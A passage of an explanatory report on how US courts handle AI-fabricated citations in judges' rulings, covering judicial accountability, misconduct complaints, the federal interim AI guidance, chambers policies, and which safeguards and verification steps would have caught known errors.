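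The judge in her case did not accept the explanation as an excuse. He found that she had violated Rule 11 by failing to review the brief. He ordered her to tell her existing clients about the finding and to file a copy of his order in every case she had in that court for five years. He also sent the order to the state bar.

### How judges answer for their errors

People harmed by a ruling, even a careless one, cannot sue the judge for damages unless the judge clearly had no jurisdiction. This absolute immunity for judicial acts lets judges decide cases without fear of being sued by whoever loses.

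Rule 11 does not apply to judges. Courts force lawyers to explain AI errors, but "that's a one-way street", Christina Frohock, a Miami law professor, told Law360. She doubted that Judges Neals and Wingate would ever explain their errors. Both did after a senator asked, but the parties could not have forced them to.

Anyone can file a formal misconduct complaint against a federal judge under a 1980 law (28 U.S.C. §§ 351–364), including people with no connection to the case, according to a digest from U.S. Courts. The complaint must allege conduct "prejudicial to the effective and expeditious administration of the business of the courts", or a disability that prevents the judge from doing the job. It goes to the chief judge of the circuit, who can dismiss it, close it because the accused judge has already taken corrective action, or appoint a committee of judges to investigate. After an investigation,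 the circuit's judicial council can censure the judge, stop assigning the judge new cases for a time, or ask the judge to retire, but only Congress can remove a judge with life tenure.

Most complaints about a ruling fail at the first step because the law excludes anything "directly related to the merits of a decision or procedural ruling". The sanctioned lawyer in the Eleventh Circuit filed a complaint accusing the judge of bias, which Chief Judge William Pryor dismissed partly under this exclusion and partly for lack of evidence. He gave the same reasons for dismissing *Judicial Complaint No. 11-25-90222*, from a man whom a magistrate judge had ordered to disclose any use of AI in his filings.

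A complaint that a ruling cites a fake case would face the same obstacle, because it challenges the ruling's correctness. A better complaint would address the judge's conduct, such as letting unchecked AI text onto the docket. Bruce Green, who directs a legal ethics center at Fordham Law School, told Law360 that issuing an opinion with nonexistent decisions or untrue facts is not "competent and diligent" work, which the judges' code of conduct requires. But he thought discipline over one such ruling was "highly unlikely". Neals and Wingate had corrected their rulings and tightened their procedures, so a chief judge could have ended the matter on that basis.

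As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public record of a misconduct complaint or formal discipline against any US judge over an AI error. People may still have complained, because complaints are confidential and published dismissals usually leave out the judge's name, as both Eleventh Circuit orders do. The Fifth Circuit's ruling against Wingate imposed no sanction, Robinson noted. In the California dog custody case, the commissioner who approved the order citing fake cases had become a judge by the time of the appeal ruling, according to Daily Journal.

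Courts can limit a judge's work without finding misconduct. In 2017, the chief judge of Wingate's court stopped assigning him new civil cases because of his backlog. There is no sign that the court did anything similar over the AI errors.

### Whether judges should face stricter treatment

State judges are more exposed to discipline than federal judges because many states have commissions that discipline them, but those commissions avoid punishing ordinary mistakes. The Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct applies a rule that a good-faith error of fact or law is not a violation, but a pattern of errors or intentional disregard of the law may be.

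According to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026), a bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would go further by making it misconduct for a judge's order to contain "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or cases that do not exist. The state's judicial conduct commission would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the error affected the outcome, and whether to impose a sanction. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Michelle Hinchey, says it would be the first law of its kind in the country and plans to push for it in 2027.

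As the newspaper describes it, the bill would cover the nonexistent case in Wingate's corrected order but not his four invented witnesses or the three real cases that the CorMedix opinion misreported. It also appears to cover a judge who signs a lawyer's proposed order without checking it. But it would apply only to New York's state judges.

The argument for strictness is that judges have more power than lawyers and punish lawyers for the same conduct. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told The Washington Times (2025) that public trust seems to require consequences, though she thought publicity was often the most effective form of accountability. The R Street Institute, a think tank, has also contrasted the sanctions lawyers face with the few formal consequences for judges.

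One argument against disciplining judges for wrong rulings is that it could threaten judicial independence. Losing parties could use the possibility of discipline to threaten judges, and judges might start deciding cases to protect themselves. Zac Henderson, a professor at UC Law San Francisco, told Law360 that errors appear to be rare compared with the enormous number of rulings. Green thought embarrassment would probably be enough to teach the two judges their lesson. Fear of discipline could also make judges less willing to admit errors, and the public learned how the 2025 errors happened only because the judges eventually admitted them.

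These are good reasons not to punish every wrong citation, but they don't show that correction and appeal are enough. CorMedix had no immediate right to appeal, and Mississippi got a correction but no explanation. Requiring judges to state publicly what was wrong and how it happened would address both problems. It would pose little threat to judicial independence, because the requirement would not depend on who won. Punishment seems easier to justify when a judge hides an error or keeps making the same one.

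### Do AI errors reduce trust in courts?

Nobody appears to have measured whether an AI error in a real ruling changed public trust in courts. Schlegel warns that courts will lose legitimacy if people come to believe that opinions are full of fake law. Amy Cyphert, the West Virginia law professor, also predicts that AI could undermine public confidence. According to Axios, her research found that judges worry about hallucinations, privacy and confidentiality, but those worries may not match how the public would respond.

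Confidence in the courts fell from 59% in 2020 to 35% in the Gallup poll that McCormack cited, according to an article in the National Law Review. Gallup recorded the 35% in 2024, before the first known US ruling with suspected AI citations became public in June 2025, so such rulings cannot have caused the drop. The article attributes the drop to backlogs, but the poll doesn't establish that.

If delay does reduce trust, AI might help. Rodriguez told Bloomberg Government that AI could have cut the wait for one 130-page ruling from ten months to two, including checking. But only 31% of respondents to a National Center for State Courts survey thought AI would help state courts work faster and more efficiently, according to 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong*, which also reports that overall trust in those courts remained strong.

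There is better evidence that people dislike the idea of AI making the decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng in which people saw AI judges' decisions as riskier and less acceptable than those of human judges. Racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority population did, possibly because they trusted human judges less. In a 2018 Pew survey, 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use an algorithm's risk score for people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable.

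Neither study is a good guide to how people would react to a human judge whose clerk used AI badly. A useful experiment would give randomly assigned groups the same story about a withdrawn ruling, but vary whether the false quotation came from AI or from a careless clerk, to test whether AI makes an error more damaging. It could also vary whether the judge explained the mistake, to test whether an honest explanation repairs some of the harm.

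### Does disclosing AI use help?

In Rev's *Survey*, 75% of Americans said disclosure should be required when AI is used in a legal setting, including 12% who wanted it only for high-stakes tasks. Rev has a commercial interest because it sells transcription services to law firms and courts.

But experiments outside the courts suggest that disclosure lowers trust. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Social Psychology Quarterly, 2026) reports that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI, because using AI seems less legitimate. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research finding that news readers can react the same way.

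The two findings are compatible, since people can want information that makes them more suspicious. If the effect carries over to courts, a judge who discloses careful use of AI would face suspicion that a colleague who uses it without saying so avoids, at least until someone finds an error in the colleague's ruling. These studies did not test judges, so the size of the effect in courts is unknown.

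## Which rules and checks now apply to AI in judges' chambers, and would they catch the errors?

As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no binding national rule on how federal judges may use AI in their chambers. The only national guidance is an interim memo of recommendations from July 2025, which the courts have not published. In practice, each judge decides how clerks and interns may use AI.

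### Grassley's inquiry and the July 2025 guidance

Most of what the public knows about the guidance comes from an inquiry by Senator Charles Grassley. On 6 October 2025, he wrote to Judges Neals and Wingate about the rulings they had withdrawn in July. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, he asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI, and whether anyone had entered nonpublic case information into it. He also asked them to restore the original rulings to the docket. He argued that judges with life tenure should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind the parties.

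Both judges answered through the Administrative Office two weeks later, and neither restored the original ruling. Robert Conrad, the judge who directs the office, added his own letter.

In that letter, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described a task force of judges, court executives, and technology and chambers staff that Conrad had set up earlier in the year. The task force wrote the interim guidance, which went out to the whole judiciary on 31 July, eight days after the two rulings came off the docket. That is probably too soon for the rulings to have prompted it. According to the letter's summary, judges and their staff should

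- not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI
- use extreme caution, especially if AI helps them with a novel legal question
- review and independently verify everything AI produces
- remember that they are accountable for all work done with AI, as is anyone who approves its use
- consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom

The letter also advises courts to consider defining which tasks staff may use locally approved tools for. It mentions no penalty for ignoring any of its advice, and a judge who considers disclosure but decides against it has still followed the letter.

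The closest thing to a public text is a short passage that Neals (2025) quoted in his reply to Grassley. It describes the guidance as "intended to allow for the use of and experimentation with AI tools" and as "only temporary guideposts" until a permanent policy is ready. The courts declined to share the memo with Bloomberg Government that December. A party who suspects a judge used AI carelessly therefore can't compare the judge's conduct with the full guidance.

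Grassley praised both judges for admitting their mistakes but, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent AI policies and guidelines".

### What has followed since

The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), which makes national policy for the federal courts, met on 10 March. Its Executive Committee picked five priorities for the next two years, covering judges' conduct, civics education, the use of resources, security and new technology systems. None mentions AI. The Budget Committee discussed the long-term cost of turning on AI tools nationwide under the judiciary's legal research contracts. Turning them on could affect chambers more than the memo did, because it would put AI into databases that clerks already use every day.

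By September 2026, the task force had 24 members under Judge Sidney Thomas of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, including the interim guidance, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Thomas expected more recommendations within the following year. The Judicial Conference would then consider them, so a permanent policy could still be a year or more away.

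In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were close to shelving a prominent AI rules project. They faced complaints about the burden on litigators and could not agree on how to define AI. The project is probably proposed Rule of Evidence 707, which Conrad had described in his letter. The rule concerns opinions produced by machine learning that a party offers at trial without an expert witness. Dropping it would not change what a law clerk may do. Conrad also wrote that no AI proposals were pending for the civil, criminal, appellate or bankruptcy rules.

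There also appeared to be no federal law requiring judges to disclose their use of AI or check its output. The New York bill on fabricated legal authority would apply only to that state's judges.

That leaves the decisions to individual courts. Judge Rodriguez told Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. He went further in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, saying, "There are no standards right now." This overlooks the interim guidance, which had been out for months, but that guidance did not give judges a list of vetted tools or any training. He described the districts as having "basically 94 independent IT departments," all struggling with the same questions.

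### What judges tell their own staff

Jaitley and colleagues asked judges about their AI policy for people who work in their chambers, then invited them to explain it. The explanations often didn't match the policy the judge had picked.

| Policy | Share of 108 judges | How one of these judges explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted (including "permitted and encouraged") | 33.3% | AI may not generate the content of orders or opinions |
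| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% | AI may be used only for research, with every source verified |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% | Clerks may use Westlaw's AI for legal research |
| No official policy | 24.1% | Staff may not use AI to draft court documents or analyze the law |
| No staff | 4.6% | Would like to use AI in Lexis or Westlaw but is not yet allowed to |

A clerk could therefore use AI for research in a chambers that prohibits it, or be barred from using it for drafting in one that encourages it. Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge that "discouraged but not formally prohibited" was ambiguous. The 20.4% is not a reliable count of chambers without AI, and the 24.1% includes judges with clear but unofficial rules. Neals's original verbal ban would have been hard to classify.

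Only 6.7% of bankruptcy judges formally prohibited AI, compared with about 26% of magistrate and district judges. Bankruptcy judges also used AI the most regularly.

In the survey, 45.5% of judges said their court administration had not offered AI training, and 15.7% were not sure. About three quarters of those offered training attended. Only 16.7% of district judges had attended any, compared with 40.0% of magistrate judges and 36.7% of bankruptcy judges. That gap matters because district judges issued both rulings withdrawn in July 2025. The survey did not ask whether clerks and interns had been trained, although a clerk and an intern used the AI tools in those two cases.

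### Guidance from other judges and from state courts

In February 2025, the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit legal research group, published *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, a set of guidelines by five judges and a professor. It offers general, nontechnical advice to state and federal judges and the people who work with them. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* reprints its principles, which begin with the idea that judicial authority belongs only to judicial officers. The guidelines are not binding, and the paper states that they are not meant to be the last word.

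Rodriguez, Magistrate Judge Maritza Braswell of Colorado and Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana started the Judicial AI Consortium in January 2026, and it had about 350 members by June. It excludes vendors and holds an open forum roughly once a quarter where judges can ask each other questions, which makes it a good place to admit a mistake or ask whether a product works. But the judges who join are presumably already interested in AI, and the consortium doesn't help chambers where only the intern is interested.

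The National Center for State Courts also offers a free training module to state and federal judges, which Rodriguez has taken and recommends. He told Law360 that the courts had been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI products and teaching judges to use them.

New York's state courts have gone further than the federal ones. An October 2025 policy requires all judges and employees to take an initial training course, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. They may use only approved AI products, and judges can forbid their own staff to use some of those. The New York State Unified Court System also requires staff to check an AI summary against the original document if colleagues will rely on the summary or the public will see it. New York's policy appears to require AI training for judges, although the National Center for State Courts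 told Law360 in June 2026 that it knew of no state that did.

California's Judicial Council required the state's 58 trial courts to write their own policies. The model policy that California Courts (2025) summarized makes users responsible for finding and correcting hallucinations. It also calls for a disclosure on work provided to the public if AI generated a substantial portion of it. Trial courts have some freedom to depart from the model, and Los Angeles has a narrower disclosure rule. Four counties, including San Francisco, made training mandatory.

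Other states are at an earlier stage. On 24 November 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) created an 18-member committee to recommend AI safeguards, training and oversight. Its members include Judge Nichole Patton of Cook County, who had told Law360 that her court had not yet discussed AI and that "we don't know if any of the judges are using AI".

### The safeguards against the known errors

The New Jersey, Mississippi and Georgia errors reached the docket in different ways, so they are a fair test of the main safeguards.

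| Safeguard | New Jersey: an intern's ChatGPT research | Mississippi: a clerk's Perplexity draft | Georgia: lawyers' proposed orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in chambers | Was in place and failed | Wingate mentioned no ban | No effect |
| Approved tools only | Depends on the list, and on the intern obeying it | Depends on the list, and on the clerk obeying it | No effect |
| Disclosure to the judge | Would have prompted checks, but the intern disclosed nothing | Unclear whether Wingate knew | Would have prompted checks of the prosecutor's draft |
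| Automated cite-checking | Catches false quotations from cases, but not the executives' invented statements | Catches the nonexistent case, but not the invented parties and witnesses | Catches nonexistent cases, but not every misused one |
| Human verification | Catches everything if someone reads the cases and the complaint | Catches everything if someone also reads the record | Catches everything if someone reads the cases |

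Neals's ban did not stop the New Jersey intern from using AI. He has since put it in writing, but that doesn't make violations easier to detect. One failure doesn't prove that bans are useless, because nobody tracks how many interns obey them. A ban inside chambers could not have prevented the Georgia errors, which came from outside.

Approving specific AI tools can protect confidential documents and steer clerks toward products that search real cases, but it does not make the output accurate. New York's approved products include the free version of ChatGPT, and the New Jersey intern used ChatGPT. New York's policy warns that an approved product may be unsuitable for a particular task. New Jersey's state courts, which are separate from the federal court where Neals sits, built a tool that keeps documents inside their own network and now has more than 2,000 users. That solves the confidentiality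 problem, but the tool runs on a publicly available model that can still hallucinate.

One surveyed judge described the approved AI tools in the federal judiciary as "basically nil". If a court allows only approved tools and has approved none, a clerk who wants to use AI must either break the rule or do without.

Disclosure to the judge would have been useful in New Jersey and in the Georgia murder case, but it depends on the person who took the shortcut to report it. Public disclosure comes too late to keep an error out of a ruling. It could still have helped the lawyers in Outlook, who might have read the CorMedix opinion's sources before citing the opinion.

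The interim guidance has the same weakness. It advises verifying all AI-generated content, which a judge can do only after learning that AI generated it. A better rule is to verify every citation, whoever or whatever produced it. One surveyed judge with no official policy came close to this, writing that staff could use AI, books or a phone call to a cousin because "I really don't care about the source, I care about the result being correct." A rule to verify every citation in everything a judge signs would also have covered the Georgia orders.

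Automated cite-checking is the easiest way to verify citations, and it would have flagged the nonexistent cases in Mississippi and Georgia in minutes. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* mentions a judge who, with her clerks, now uses AI to look for hallucinated cases before sending out orders. In the Northwestern survey, one judge reported using WestCheck to verify citations, and another reported that clerks "AI check" the parties' briefs.

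Courts could also run this check before a brief reaches chambers. The federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits already use AI to screen tens of thousands of filings for compliance with local rules. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit said that the software does not reject filings, and that the clerk's office uses its results to ask people to fix and refile their documents. Looking up each cited case at the same stage would be a fairly small addition. If the court asked the filer to explain a flagged case instead of rejecting the brief, it would also limit the harm when the software mistakes a real case for a fake one.

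Human verification is the only safeguard in the table that could have caught every error, but only if the reviewer read the right documents. Wingate's new rule that every cited case must come with a Westlaw printout would have exposed the nonexistent case in his order, since there was nothing to print. In New Jersey, the same rule would have given the reviewer the three misreported decisions, but the reviewer would still have had to read them. The rule would not have caught the errors about the four Mississippi witnesses. To catch those, Wingate would also have to require copies of the declarations and the docket's list of parties.

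Neals and Wingate both said that their drafts had skipped review, but neither described a new check at the point of docketing. A simple remedy would be for the person who dockets a ruling to first get the judge's written approval of that exact file. Wingate's printouts may help a little, because a draft without them is visibly unfinished.

Other judges might not adopt any of this. The Volokh Conspiracy predicted that some district judges would add the necessary layers of review, but that those who delegate much of their work to clerks would not.

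### A hypothetical ruling with 30 AI citations

Suppose that AI supplies 30 citations for a draft and that each one independently has a 2% chance of being invented. These numbers are an illustration, although the Princeton study found rates both below and above 2% for recent ChatGPT models. The chance that the draft contains at least one invented case is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

Now suppose that someone checks the draft and catches 95% of invented cases. Each citation then has a 0.1% chance of being invented and getting through, so the chance that at least one remains is

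1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

This assumes that the check always happens. If a busy chambers skips it for one ruling in 20, the average risk is

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 45% ≈ 5%

Even a perfect check would leave a risk of about 2.3% if the chambers skipped it that often, nearly as much as the imperfect check leaves when nobody skips it. A chambers that already checks carefully could gain more by checking every draft than by improving the check.

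The example leaves out the tendency of invented citations to occur together. Fewer drafts would therefore contain any, but a bad draft would contain more of them. Bad drafts would also be easier to spot, because a reviewer who finds one fake case will probably look harder at the rest. The example also leaves out that the 5% a check misses are likely to be the most believable ones, so a second reviewer may miss them too.

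The calculation also covers only invented cases. Misstated holdings are harder to catch. The best AI checker in the Princeton study found 83% of them, and at that rate, a 2% chance of error per citation would leave a risk of almost 10%. The calculation excludes invented witnesses and executives' statements because they are not citations to cases.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Careful checking of legal research uses up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose it takes two minutes to look up each of the 30 citations and ten minutes to read enough of each decision to confirm what it says. The lookups take an hour, most of which software can save, but the reading takes five hours.

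A clerk who works without AI has to do that reading too, so it isn't extra work created by using AI. AI can legitimately save only the time spent finding the cases. If finding them normally takes four hours and AI does it in a few minutes, a clerk who reads everything still saves nearly four hours. Skipping the reading as well saves about nine hours, and a clerk who gives in to that temptation can end up with a case in the draft that nobody has read.

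AI saves more time relative to the time spent checking it when the record is long. If a tool links each point in a summary to a page of the transcript, a clerk can confirm a point in a minute, while finding it among 5,000 pages could take hours, though checking the summary for omissions is still slow.

Rodriguez's estimate that AI could cut the work on one long ruling from ten months to two is a projection, because he had AI draft findings only after issuing his own. By then he knew the case thoroughly, so he could check a draft much faster than a judge seeing the evidence for the first time.

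Another judge in the Northwestern survey reached the opposite conclusion after letting the law clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel. The chambers agreed that the risks of using AI for case research and decisions outweighed the benefits, and the judge formally banned it for those purposes. Neither experience settles the question for other chambers, and nobody appears to have published data on how long judges and clerks spend checking AI's work.
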